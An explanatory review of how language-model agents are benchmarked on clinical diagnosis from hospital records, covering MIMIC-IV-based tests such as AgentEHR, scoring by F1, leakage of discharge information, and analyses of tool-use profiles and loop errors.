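# Evaluating language-model agents on clinical diagnosis: tool use, valid answers and unsafe shortcuts

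## What does an accuracy score leave out when an agent makes a diagnosis?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works in steps, calling software tools and reading their results before it answers. One medical use is diagnosis from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's store of each patient's laboratory results, notes, orders, medications and diagnosis codes. The agent receives a short description of the patient, searches the record and names one or more diagnoses. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with reference answers and a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the agent's diagnosis matches the recorded one.

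Most of the evidence comes from simulations on old records, and most of those records come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database built from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) lists its contents as measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes without identifying details. *M3*, a paper on querying the database in plain language, cites the archive that distributes it for a count of about 365,000 people and 546,000 hospital stays. An agent working on these records can see a scan only if one was taken at the time, and its answer doesn't affect the patient.

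### The loop and the trajectory

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software carries out. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave models functions including lab.search. To find a patient's latest magnesium level, the model writes the function's name with the patient's number and the code for magnesium. The software runs the search and adds the raw result to the text the model reads next. The model may then search again, or stop and answer. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory is called the harness.

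Liao, Xuan and colleagues (2026) formalize this loop in *AgentEHR*. At step *i*, the agent chooses an action *aᵢ* based on its instructions and the history of earlier actions and observations. The database returns an observation *oᵢ*, and the pair (*aᵢ*, *oᵢ*) is added to the history. The loop repeats until the agent issues a stopping action and a final answer *Y*. The trajectory is the logged sequence of these pairs, ending in *Y*.

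A trajectory records what an agent did, but it is a limited guide to the agent's reasoning. It shows that the agent requested an ultrasound report and what the report contained, but not whether the report influenced the diagnosis. The agent's own explanation may not settle this either, because, as *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, an explanation can omit the findings that led to the decision.

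### Two kinds of measure

An outcome measure, such as accuracy, is a score of *Y* alone. When the agent returns a list of diagnoses, researchers often use F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision *P* is the share of the agent's diagnoses that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the recorded diagnoses that the agent found. If a patient has three recorded diagnoses and the agent lists four, of which two are correct, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57.

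A process measure is a score of how the agent reached its answer, such as the share of patients for whom the agent requested a physical examination. Computing it requires the trajectory. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most emphasise outcome measures such as accuracy and F1, while fewer assess tool selection or whether a reader can trace an answer to its evidence.

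In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman arrives with upper abdominal pain and vomiting. Her recorded diagnosis is acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. The main alternative is acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder that can start with the same pain. Agent A requests her blood level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, and finds it is eight times the upper limit of normal. It then requests the ultrasound report, which describes a normal gallbladder, and answers "acute pancreatitis". Agent B reads the presenting complaint, calls no tool and gives the same answer, so both get full marks for accuracy.

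Over enough patients, wrong guesses will lower agent B's accuracy score. Results from Bao and colleagues suggest by how much. Their system, Decision2Care, chooses each step from listed options and assigns a probability to every option, so they could see which diagnosis it would have coded at any point. Across 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases, that diagnosis was correct in 59.3% of cases from the history alone and in 86.5% after the work-up. An agent that always stopped at the history would therefore score about 27 points lower. But the same figures imply that more than half of the correct final diagnoses were already correct before the first test. For those patients, the accuracy score is the same whether or not the agent investigates.

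Agent B's habit would also fail some real patients. In one of Bao and colleagues' cases, the history suggested pancreatitis, as in the invented example, but an abdominal ultrasound then raised the probability of cholecystitis from 0.26 to 0.97. Their results also support the choice of lipase as the decisive test. When they withheld the lipase and amylase results and repeated the diagnosis, accuracy on pancreatitis admissions fell by 54 percentage points, while withholding the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference.

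An agent's chance of guessing the right diagnosis depends on how much the opening text reveals. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same admissions. The models named the right diagnostic group in 25.4% of cases from a reconstruction of what staff knew at triage, and in 39.7% from summaries of the kind that benchmark builders write afterwards. Deleting the names of diseases did not change the gap. Some of the gap may not come from hindsight, because MIMIC-IV contains no doctor's note from the moment of arrival, and a doctor at the bedside might have elicited the same symptoms. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. Whatever the cause of the gap, a more detailed opening text lets an agent do well while investigating less.

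*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, 2026) lists agent B's fault, which clinicians call premature closure, among the failures that endpoint scoring cannot detect. Endpoint scoring also misses the opposite fault. An agent C that requested every scan and blood test before naming pancreatitis would also earn full marks, though in a hospital the excess would cost money and expose the patient to needless procedures. The paper also points out that process is difficult to score because good care usually allows several safe routes. A scoring rule that required exactly agent A's two requests would mark down an equally careful agent that read a CT report instead of the ultrasound. The paper proposes that clinicians define a range of acceptable practice, which is expensive and leaves room for disagreement about where the range ends.

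### Valid, supported, adequately investigated

Writers on medical agents use "grounding" and "reliability" for several properties that don't always occur together, so it helps to ask three separate questions about an answer.

Many benchmarks count an answer as valid only if it matches an entry on a fixed list, called the candidate space. If agent A writes "inflamed pancreas, probably from a stone", a person or program has to match that wording to an entry, a step called candidate grounding. Passing this step is little evidence that the diagnosis is correct. On cholecystitis, Decision2Care gave 144 wrong answers over five runs, and 103 of them were valid codes for a different condition, gallstones without cholecystitis.

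Evidence grounding means backing a conclusion with findings that are in the patient's record. Agent B does better on this than one might expect. It can cite upper abdominal pain and vomiting to justify its answer, and a checker will find both in the record.

Agent B fails only on whether its investigation was adequate, because it never looked for a result that could have changed its diagnosis. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores evidence grounding and procedure separately from the verdict. All 16 systems tested scored lower once a correct verdict counted only if the agent had avoided shortcuts that clinicians prohibit.

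"Reliability" can also mean giving the same result on repetition. Decision2Care's accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 87.0% across five runs, but an agent that guessed from the complaint every time could be just as stable.

### How the tests developed

The work described in this part is historical, and the models are several generations old. The first widely used tests were examination questions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that model scores on the United States medical licensing examination rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, against a pass mark of 60%. These questions made it easy to compare what models knew. But each question contained all the information needed to answer it, so models didn't have to gather any, and there was no investigation to score.

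In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) required models to request the information they needed for a diagnosis. They used the MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis, 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. The model started with only the history of the present illness. In each round it wrote a thought, then either requested a physical examination, a laboratory test or an imaging report, or gave its diagnosis and treatment plan. The harness returned the recorded result or a notice that none existed. To avoid revealing the diagnosis, Hager and colleagues excluded patients whose history named the disease, cut radiology reports down to their findings and blanked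 out remaining mentions of the diagnosis. In a second version of the test, they gave the model all the relevant findings at once.

| Model | Accuracy, findings supplied | Accuracy, model requests findings | Patients for whom the model requested a physical examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% | 98.1% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% | 87.7% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% | 63.9% |

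All three models lost 11 to 13 points of accuracy when they had to gather the evidence themselves. They rank differently on the last column, a process measure, than on accuracy. Llama 2 Chat requested the examination, which every relevant guideline recommends, for almost every patient, but its diagnoses were the least accurate. WizardLM skipped the examination for more than a third of patients, yet its accuracy was within about a point of the best.

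Missing tests explain only part of the loss in accuracy. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes for only 56.5% of the pancreatitis patients and diagnosed 44.1% of them correctly. But the models also misread the results they had. Given a laboratory value and its normal range, they recognised low results as low between 26.5% and 70.2% of the time. They also called tools that did not exist once every two to five patients. More evidence sometimes made their diagnoses worse. Llama 2 Chat, for example, diagnosed cholecystitis better from radiology reports alone than from the full set of findings.

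Hager and colleagues concluded that the models were unfit for autonomous clinical decisions. The MIMIC-IV licence barred them from sending data to outside servers, so they could test only downloadable models derived from Llama 2, and newer models have since scored higher. Bao and colleagues tested an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 on 383 admissions with the same four diseases, and its accuracy ranged from 91.0% (cholecystitis) to 99.2% (appendicitis). The cases and harness differ, so the improvement does not measure progress in the models alone. All three language models that Bao and colleagues ran in that agent scored above 98% on appendicitis, so accuracy barely distinguishes them there. Researchers still use Hager and colleagues' 2024 cases, for instance in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026).

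AgentClinic, which first circulated in 2024 and appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, added conversation. The model under test plays the doctor and has 20 turns. Other models play the patient, supply test results and act as a moderator who judges the diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues found that a model's score on the original examination questions only weakly predicted its accuracy when the same material was presented as a conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at 62.1%, and GPT-4 reached about 52%. When they cut GPT-4 to 10 turns, its accuracy fell to 25%, partly because it sometimes gave no diagnosis.

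They also measured coverage, the share of the relevant facts in the original question that the doctor managed to extract. For GPT-4 it averaged 72% in cases with a correct diagnosis and 63% in the rest. This early process measure was higher when the outcome was correct, as one would expect, but the difference is small, and difficult cases could plausibly have lowered both coverage and accuracy. The simulation also adds noise. GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 52% to 46% when a weaker model played the patient, and clinicians who read the dialogues noticed that the simulated laboratory sometimes left out values. AgentClinic is still in use, for example in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), but benchmarks that return recorded results avoid the need to simulate a laboratory.

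MedAgentBench, from January 2025, tested agents on hospital record software. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks, and Jiang and colleagues built a working copy of a record system with 100 Stanford patients and over 700,000 data elements. The agent had nine functions for searching the record and adding entries, and at most eight rounds. Some tasks only required looking something up, while others also required an order, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a replacement dose if it was low. The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks on a single attempt, with 85.33% on queries and 54.00% on actions. The score was again mostly an outcome measure, since graders compared the final response with a reference or checked the content of the order. None of the task types was diagnosis. Later benchmarks, including PhysicianBench and AgentEHR, set longer tasks.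 Chatrath and colleagues describe PhysicianBench as scoring checkpoints along the way, and AgentEHR requires the agent to derive diagnoses from raw hospital tables.

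## How is a diagnosis test on raw hospital records built and scored?

In the diagnosis task of AgentEHR, a benchmark that Liao and colleagues published in January 2026, the agent gets access to one patient's stored records instead of a written case. It has to return every diagnosis that the hospital recorded for the current stay. In the benchmark's other five tasks, the agent predicts laboratory tests, microbiology tests, prescriptions, procedures or the patient's next ward.

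### From hospital tables to a test case

In each case, the agent receives a patient identifier *p*, a reference time *t* and an instruction *I*. The patient's records are in a single database file, with separate tables for admissions, laboratory results, prescriptions, radiology reports and so on. In the main set of diagnosis cases, this file holds about 3,000 records in 24 tables on average and spans about a year. The instruction is to act as a diagnostician and find "all plausible diagnoses" for the patient's current condition. The agent has up to 100 turns to search the tables and ends the case by submitting a list of names from a table of valid diagnoses.

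The reference answer comes from the hospital's diagnosis codes. American hospitals describe each stay with codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. These codes are very fine-grained, with separate ones for the left and right side of the body, for instance. Liao and colleagues started from 109,775 raw diagnosis codes for MIMIC-IV and converted each one to a category in the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), a public scheme that groups clinically similar ICD codes. This left 283 possible diagnoses.

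The grouping keeps an agent from losing marks over clinically unimportant details, but it also hides some errors that matter. When Bao and colleagues' system missed cholecystitis, it usually chose the code for gallstones without cholecystitis. The CCS puts both conditions under biliary tract disease, so AgentEHR would score the same mistake as correct.

Liao and colleagues also had to choose which admissions to use. In a purely random draw, a few very frequent conditions would have supplied most of the labels. To avoid this, they gave each candidate case a weight,

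*w* = (1/*n*) Σ 1/Count(*y*),

where the sum runs over the case's *n* labels and Count(*y*) is the number of times label *y* occurs in the data. A label that occurs 50,000 times adds 0.00002 to the sum, and one that occurs 500 times adds a hundred times as much. Cases at or below the mean weight went into a common pool and the rest into a rare pool. Liao and colleagues drew 600 cases from each pool, favouring those with higher weights, and dropped any without an admission record. That left 528 common cases with 12.0 labels each on average, and 559 rare cases with 6.1. A third set contains 600 cases from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same hospital.

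Because *w* is an average, one unusual diagnosis counts for more in a short list than in a long one, which may be why the rare cases have about half as many labels. Because of the sampling, even the common set has a higher proportion of less frequent conditions than a hospital would see, so an average score on it doesn't estimate how well the agent would do on a hospital's usual mix of patients.

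### Scoring a list of diagnoses

AgentEHR scores each list of diagnoses by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose a patient has 12 labels and the agent lists 10 diagnoses, of which 6 are correct. Precision, the share of listed diagnoses that are correct, is 6/10 = 0.60. Recall, the share of labels the agent found, is 6/12 = 0.50. F1 is then (2 × 0.60 × 0.50)/1.10, or about 0.55. Equivalently, F1 is twice the number of correct diagnoses divided by the combined length of the two lists, or 2 × 6/(10 + 12).

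F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. An agent that listed all 283 categories for this patient would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.08. If it named only one diagnosis and was right, it would have perfect precision but an F1 of 0.15.

Between these extremes, F1 rewards a fair amount of guessing. By the second form of the formula, adding a diagnosis raises the expected score whenever its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. For the agent with six correct answers out of 10, that threshold is 27%. An agent tuned to F1 would therefore list many conditions that it believes the patient probably does not have. That would be a bad habit in a real chart, because another doctor might act on the list.

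F1 also gives every label the same weight. An agent that misses metastatic cancer loses as much as one that misses an underactive thyroid.

Liao and colleagues also ran the agent repeatedly on the same cases and report a second score, Best@K, which is the expected F1 of the best answer among *K* randomly chosen runs. If three runs on a case score 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, Best@1 is 0.47, Best@2 is 0.57 and Best@3 is 0.60. The score rose with *K*, which Liao and colleagues take as evidence that the benchmark is difficult but solvable. However, some of that rise would occur even if the runs differed only by luck. Picking the best run also requires the reference labels, which nobody has for a new patient, so Best@K is an upper limit on what repeated runs could achieve.

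### Two minutes before discharge

MIMIC-IV does not record when a diagnosis code was entered, so Liao and colleagues dated every code one minute before the patient's discharge. They then set the reference time one minute before that and removed all later observations. The agent therefore works from the record up to two minutes before discharge, which covers almost the entire stay.

The paper's worked example shows how this changes the task. A man with cancer of the ampulla, where the bile duct opens into the bowel, came in with worsening abdominal pain and left six days later. The agent read the admission record, the laboratory results and a CT report that described growing liver metastases and a clot in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. It then opened the discharge summary, which listed the doctors' primary and secondary diagnoses, and searched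 the table of valid categories for phrases such as "ampullary carcinoma" and "ivc thrombosis".

From that point on, the agent was translating the doctors' conclusions into official names, which is coding rather than diagnosis. Removing the summary would have made the task harder, but the doctors' conclusions would still have shown in other parts of the record, such as the man's medication list. It included levothyroxine, citalopram, and digoxin with diltiazem, which point to a thyroid disorder, depression and an abnormal heart rhythm, all of which were among the reference labels. *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026), which also uses all of an admission's ICD codes as its target, calls the task "clinical code forecasting", a more exact name than "diagnosis" for this kind of target.

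The codes describe the whole stay, including any complications that developed on the ward, so an earlier cut-off would not solve the problem by itself. An agent stopped on the first evening would lose marks for not predicting a pneumonia that began on day five. A late cut-off is consistent with these labels, and a test of early diagnosis needs different labels as well as an earlier cut-off.

For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a clinician selected 19 diseases that an agent could diagnose with the available tools, and filters picked 10,000 matching admissions. The agent reviews the history and requests an examination of a specific body part or orders tests to reach a diagnosis, much as in Hager and colleagues' study. This is closer to what a doctor does in an emergency department, but it covers far fewer conditions than AgentEHR. *ClinEnv* (2026) also covers many conditions, with 2,128 distinct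 ICD codes, and divides each admission into stages. The agent questions simulated sources such as a nurse and a laboratory, and the patient-history source contains discharge summaries from earlier stays.

### Are billing codes a fair answer key?

In the ampullary cancer case, the printed reference list has 17 entries but only 13 distinct labels, because several ICD codes fall into one category. The agent gave 10 diagnoses and matched seven labels, for a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.61.

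The three answers that count as wrong are cancer of the pancreas, anaemia and abdominal pain. The discharge summary lists chronic anaemia and abdominal pain among the patient's diagnoses, but neither has a matching label. The patient also had pancreatic cancer, and the agent probably lost that mark because the hospital's code for it falls under "Cancer of other GI organs; peritoneum".

The six labels that the agent missed are just as mixed. Three of them, "Residual codes; unclassified", "Other aftercare" and a category for screening and history of mental health and substance abuse, are hardly diagnoses. A fourth probably covers the ampullary cancer. Another is lung cancer, which does not appear in the published steps. Only "Fluid and electrolyte disorders" is a clear clinical miss, because the agent had seen a sodium level of 127 to 130, well below normal, but did not list the disorder.

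The score of 0.61 understates the agent's medical judgement because several of the lost marks reflect coding conventions, but it also overstates it because the agent had read the doctors' conclusions. One example is not enough to establish how often either happens. Liao and colleagues chose this one to illustrate their method, and a language model condensed the log for print.

There is still a reasonable case for using the codes. They exist for every admission, cover every specialty, and were assigned by people with no stake in the benchmark. Having a panel of clinicians relabel more than a thousand long records would be expensive. Since all models face the same labels, random coding errors distort comparisons between models less than they distort absolute scores.

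However, coding conventions follow patterns that an agent can learn. RetroSum, the agent method that Liao and colleagues propose alongside the benchmark, can store lessons from training cases after comparing its answers with the reference labels. One stored lesson is to check a suspected diagnosis against its ICD-10 code to find the most specific category. Doing this may well raise F1, but it would not make the agent better at working out what is wrong with a patient.

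### Records that did not exist yet

Leakage occurs when an agent can read information that would not have been available when the prediction is made. Liao and colleagues report several steps to prevent it, including removing the discharge time, the discharge destination and the flag for death in hospital from the admissions table. Yet the admissions record in their worked example includes the discharge date.

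Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the benchmark's time rules more closely in *CLINSEEKAGENT* because they wanted to run their own agent on it. They found that the benchmark, which they call AgentEHR-Bench, filters each table by its first time column and keeps every selected row whole. An admissions row is selected by its admission time but also contains all three fields that Liao and colleagues report removing, and the same table contains a copy of the discharge summary's text. Laboratory results are selected by specimen collection time, although they reached the record later. Tables without a time column are not filtered.

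One diagnosis case has a reference time of 17:47. The hospital's system stored the discharge summary at 18:19, but the summary's nominal time is midnight at the start of that day. The original rule therefore let the agent read the summary, which gives the discharge diagnosis, a flare of Crohn's disease (an inflammatory bowel disease). Wu and colleagues offer this as an example and do not count how many other cases have the same fault.

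The replacement rule is based on when records became available. A note must have been both written and stored before the reference time, and a radiology report must have been final. Laboratory results appear only once the system has stored them. Fields about discharge and death stay hidden until discharge, and for diagnosis questions the agent never sees the codes for the stay in question.

This is a clear improvement, but the task still isn't early diagnosis, because the reference time remains two minutes before discharge. The agent can read nearly all of the stay's test results, scan reports and prescriptions. It can also read the discharge summary if, for example, a doctor finished it in the morning and the patient left in the afternoon.

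### The scores in January and in October 2026

The January paper's simplest baseline is ReAct, a harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, without the summaries or stored lessons of RetroSum. On the common diagnosis cases, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 42.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and Grok-4.1-fast 38.4. The three open Qwen3 models scored between 9.6 and 18.4. The smallest model's score fell from 9.6 to 8.6 on the rare cases and 4.0 on MIMIC-III, whose records are much denser (about 1,000 entries in nine days). The best diagnosis score in the paper was 47.3, for Grok-4.1-fast with RetroSum. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

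The latest published scores are in the October 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper. They ran each model in their own harness, ClinSeekAgent, on 100 questions for each of five tasks, leaving out prescriptions. The table gives a selection of the scores.

| Model | Diagnosis F1 | Average F1, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.5 | 31.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.0 | 31.6 |
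| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0 | 38.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.8 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.7 | 33.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.8 | 25.9 |
| ClinSeek-35B-A3B | 41.7 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.4 | 19.5 |

ClinSeek-35B-A3B is the Qwen model in the last row after Wu and colleagues trained it on trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol.

For a patient with 12 labels and an agent that gives 10 answers, an F1 of 50 means five or six correct diagnoses. The 4.1-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half a diagnosis per patient. It may also be noise, because each model answered only 100 diagnosis questions, once each. Wu and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way for their trained model's gain over its base model across all 500 questions. A similar comparison on 100 questions would have an interval of roughly five points either way. On that rough estimate, the order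 of the top four models on diagnosis is uncertain, including the apparent drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to the newer Opus 5.

The models rank differently on average score than on diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average by more than three points, though it is only fourth on diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 falls behind mostly on procedures, where it scores 28.7 against 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single figure for "AgentEHR performance" can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does on diagnosis.

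Newer models are probably better at this task, but the difference between January's 42.7 and October's 51.1 isn't a reliable measure of the improvement. The January score is an average over 528 common cases, while the October score covers 100 questions from the benchmark's test split. The harness also changed. Liao and colleagues allowed 100 turns and a context of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their agent could search medical literature. Wu and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and gave the agent 16 tools for the patient's record, with no literature search.

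The rules on which records agents could see also changed, which probably lowered scores, since the October agents could no longer read a summary that doctors had not yet filed. More rounds and stronger models would raise scores. Because no model appears in both sets of results, there is no common baseline for separating these effects.

Earlier results from the same project can't be used to measure the effect of leakage either, because the tools and the model's training also changed. On their project page from May 2026, Wu and colleagues described a harness with 20 tools, including web search, and a version of ClinSeek-35B-A3B trained with Claude Opus 4.6 as its teacher. By October they had dropped web search and changed the teacher to GPT-5.6 Sol. Measuring the effect of leakage would require running one model in one harness on the same cases under both sets of time rules.

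## What do an agent's tool choices show about how it works?

An agent can reach the same F1 on AgentEHR in 15 well-chosen steps or in 90 repetitive ones. To compare how agents work, Liao and colleagues sorted the agents' tool calls by function and calculated each function's share. They interpret these shares as a sign of quality, in which weak agents keep fetching records while strong ones move on to reasoning and naming diagnoses. The pattern is fairly clear, but several things other than quality could produce it.

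### Nineteen tools in five categories

| Category | Number of tools | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 7 | Read the patient's data | `get_records_by_time` returns the entries in one table between two dates |
| Candidate | 3 | Search the list of valid answers | `get_candidates_by_keyword` finds the valid diagnoses that contain a given word |
| Table | 3 | Describe how the database is organised | `get_column_names` lists the columns of a table |
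| Inner | 2 | Plan or end the run | `think` stores a written plan or an interim conclusion |
| Knowledge | 4 | Search medical literature | `retrieve_pubmed` fetches abstracts of research papers |

A tool-category profile is the set of shares

*p*(*c*) = *n*(*c*)/*N*,

where *n*(*c*) is the number of calls to tools in category *c* and *N* is the number of calls in all categories together.

The published run on the man with ampullary cancer has 20 steps. One is a summary that the harness inserted rather than a tool call. Of the 19 tool calls, eight looked up table descriptions, seven read records, two stored the agent's reasoning, one searched the candidate list and one submitted the answer. With the submission counted as an inner call, the profile is 42% table, 37% record, 16% inner, 5% candidate and 0% knowledge.

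On the diagnosis task, tool-use profiles differed by model and by harness. Liao and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, their smallest Qwen model, in ReAct and in Reflexion, a harness in which the model criticises its own attempts. In both harnesses, over 60% of its calls went to record tools. Stronger models used candidate and inner tools for a larger share of their calls. Liao and colleagues attribute the small model's repeated database queries to trouble finding the relevant evidence.

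A high share of record calls is not a fault in itself, because a person diagnosing a patient from a file would presumably spend most of the time reading it. Liao and colleagues don't report how doctors use tools on the same task, so when they call a pattern of tool use "expert", their standard is GPT-5-mini's behavior.

### RetroSum and the profile of a stronger model

Liao and colleagues designed RetroSum for long runs. They compare it with ReSum, an older method that periodically replaces the run's history with a summary, so the agent continues from the summary alone. The summary may omit a detail that looks irrelevant at step 5, and the agent then no longer has it when a result at step 25 makes it important.

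RetroSum also writes a summary every 10 steps, but it goes back over the whole history each time. At step *j*, the new summary is

*S*(*j*) = *M*(*H*rec, *S*(*j* − 10), *H*dist, *X*),

where *M* is the same language model acting as summariser, *H*rec is the last 10 steps, *H*dist is everything before them, *S*(*j* − 10) is the previous summary and *X* is the task. The new summary replaces the old one. The agent then continues with the full history and the summary side by side. A second version adds the stored lessons, taken from the most similar training case.

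Diagnosis scores on the common cases, as F1 from 0 to 100, were as follows.

| Model | ReAct | ReSum | RetroSum | RetroSum with stored lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 9.6 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 18.4 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.7 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.7 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 38.4 | 38.2 | 42.7 | 47.3 |

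Liao and colleagues also tested the two changes to ReSum separately for Qwen3-30B. Giving only the summariser access to the whole history left the diagnosis score at 17.6, almost the same as with ReSum. Giving only the acting agent access raised it to 22.6. At this summary interval, most of the gain on diagnosis came from letting the agent see the raw history, and very little came from better summaries. The summariser's access mattered more when 15 or more steps passed between summaries.

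RetroSum also changed the profiles, with a consistently higher share of candidate calls than in the baseline harnesses. Liao and colleagues write that the profile of small models running RetroSum "resembles" GPT-5-mini's in those harnesses. They conclude that the method leads weak models to adopt the efficient patterns of tool use found in strong ones.

The paper supports "resembles" with a chart but gives no similarity statistic. A simple one would be half the sum of the absolute differences between two profiles, which is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they share no category. It would show how much closer RetroSum brings the small model to GPT-5-mini.

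The diagnosis scores differ much more than the tool-use profiles reportedly do. Qwen3-30B with RetroSum scored 23.7, or 25.1 with stored lessons, against 42.7 for GPT-5-mini in ReAct. RetroSum closed less than half of the original 33-point gap. The new mix of tools may not have caused any of that improvement, because RetroSum also changed the agent's memory.

### Which parts of the record the agents read

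Liao and colleagues also counted which tables of the patient's database the agents opened. Every model relied heavily on the laboratory results table. The smaller Qwen models kept returning to it, while GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.1-fast spread their queries over more tables. Grok-4.1-fast stood out for using the triage table, which holds the vital signs and first assessment from the emergency department. The smaller models relied more on the admissions table. Liao and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models build a fuller clinical picture, while smaller ones stick to basic administrative data.

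However, the admissions table in this benchmark contains much more than administrative data. Liao and colleagues moved the presenting complaint and social history into it from the discharge summary. In the ampullary cancer case, one call to this table returned the man's cancer history and current symptoms. The table also holds the copy of the discharge summary that Wu and colleagues found. Querying it first is a sensible way for an agent to learn a lot about the patient quickly.

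Another weakness of the comparison between models is that the table counts are averages over harnesses, and the models did not all run in the same ones. The scores cover eight set-ups for each of the two smaller Qwen models but only four for GPT-5-mini and Grok-4.1-fast. The additional set-ups include Reflexion and two variants of ReflecTool, a harness that stores lessons about individual tools. Liao and colleagues report that agents in both harnesses concentrate on fewer tables, so the harnesses may cause some of the narrow reading that they attribute to small models. A fair comparison would use only the four set-ups that all the models share.

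It is also unclear whether reading more tables is better. Agents running ReSum or the basic version of RetroSum read widely, while agents running RetroSum with stored lessons concentrated on fewer tables. Yet the stored lessons raised the diagnosis score of all five models. The paper presents wide reading as a strength of the first group and focus as a strength of the second. If both are strengths, the number of tables an agent opens does not show whether it read well.

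### When does repetition become a loop?

A profile also doesn't show repetition, because 30 different record calls look the same in it as 30 copies of one call. Liao and colleagues define three loop errors to capture such repetition.

The simplest pattern is a tool repeat, in which the agent makes the same call with the same parameters on five consecutive turns. In the published example, an agent searched the admissions table for the word "vomiting" ten times in a row, even though the first search found nothing.

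A single-tool loop is a run of ten consecutive calls to one tool with nearly identical parameters. The test for "nearly identical" compares two parameter strings *P*₁ and *P*₂ by

*S* = 2*K*/(|*P*₁| + |*P*₂|),

where *K* is the number of matching characters and the bars stand for the length of a string. Parameters count as similar if *S* is above 0.95.

The third error is the multi-tool cyclic loop, in which an agent makes more than 15 similar calls over the whole run, with other calls in between. One agent searched the patient's prescriptions for sodium chloride at steps 29, 41 and 99.

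The weakness of the last two definitions is that similar text can stand for different medical questions. In the single-tool loop example, an agent fetched laboratory results by code number and tried 50889, 50894, 50883 and 50882, among others. As printed, each set of parameters is 96 characters long. The sets for the last two codes differ in one character, so *S* is 2 × 95/192, or 0.99. But 50883 is direct bilirubin, which doctors use to assess the liver and bile ducts, and 50882 is bicarbonate, which reflects the balance of acids in the blood.

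This agent was inefficient because it guessed at codes, the first two of which returned nothing, when a single database query could have fetched all the results. But it was learning something new about the patient, unlike the agent that searched ten times for "vomiting". A careful agent that read ten relevant results one at a time would get the same label.

Another problem is that the limit of 15 is a fixed count. Sixteen similar calls make up 18% of a run with 90 calls but 80% of a run with 20, so long runs are much more likely to count as loops even if the agent repeats itself at the same rate.

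*PhysicianBench* (2026), by contrast, stops a run when the same call has returned the same output five times in a row. Requiring the same output protects an agent that repeats a search to check whether a new result has arrived. The harness also stops a run after five repeats of the same error, or when the same batch of calls recurs five times within ten steps. None of these rules covers near-identical calls, so the agent that was guessing at laboratory codes could have continued.

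*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) uses human judgement instead. An annotator reads the trajectory alongside the reference evidence, without knowing which model produced it or how it scored, and decides whether a loop was unproductive. An empty result alone does not count as the agent's error. This method is closer to what evaluators want to know, but it takes more work and depends on the annotator being right.

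Liao and colleagues report that RetroSum with stored lessons made 92.3% fewer errors than ReasoningBank, a harness that stores reasoning strategies from earlier runs. The comparison favors RetroSum because ReasoningBank had the lowest diagnosis score of all the methods on Qwen3-30B, an F1 of 3.9. The error count also combines six types of error, including calls to nonexistent tools and runs that never search the candidate list, so it does not show how many loops RetroSum prevented.

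### Long runs and early stops

With the weaker models, nearly 500 ReasoningBank runs reached the benchmark's limit of 100 turns. The set has only 528 cases, so if these runs all came from one model, almost none of its runs ended before the limit. That would probably explain the F1 of 3.9. ReSum runs also often reached the limit, while most RetroSum runs took between 20 and 40 turns.

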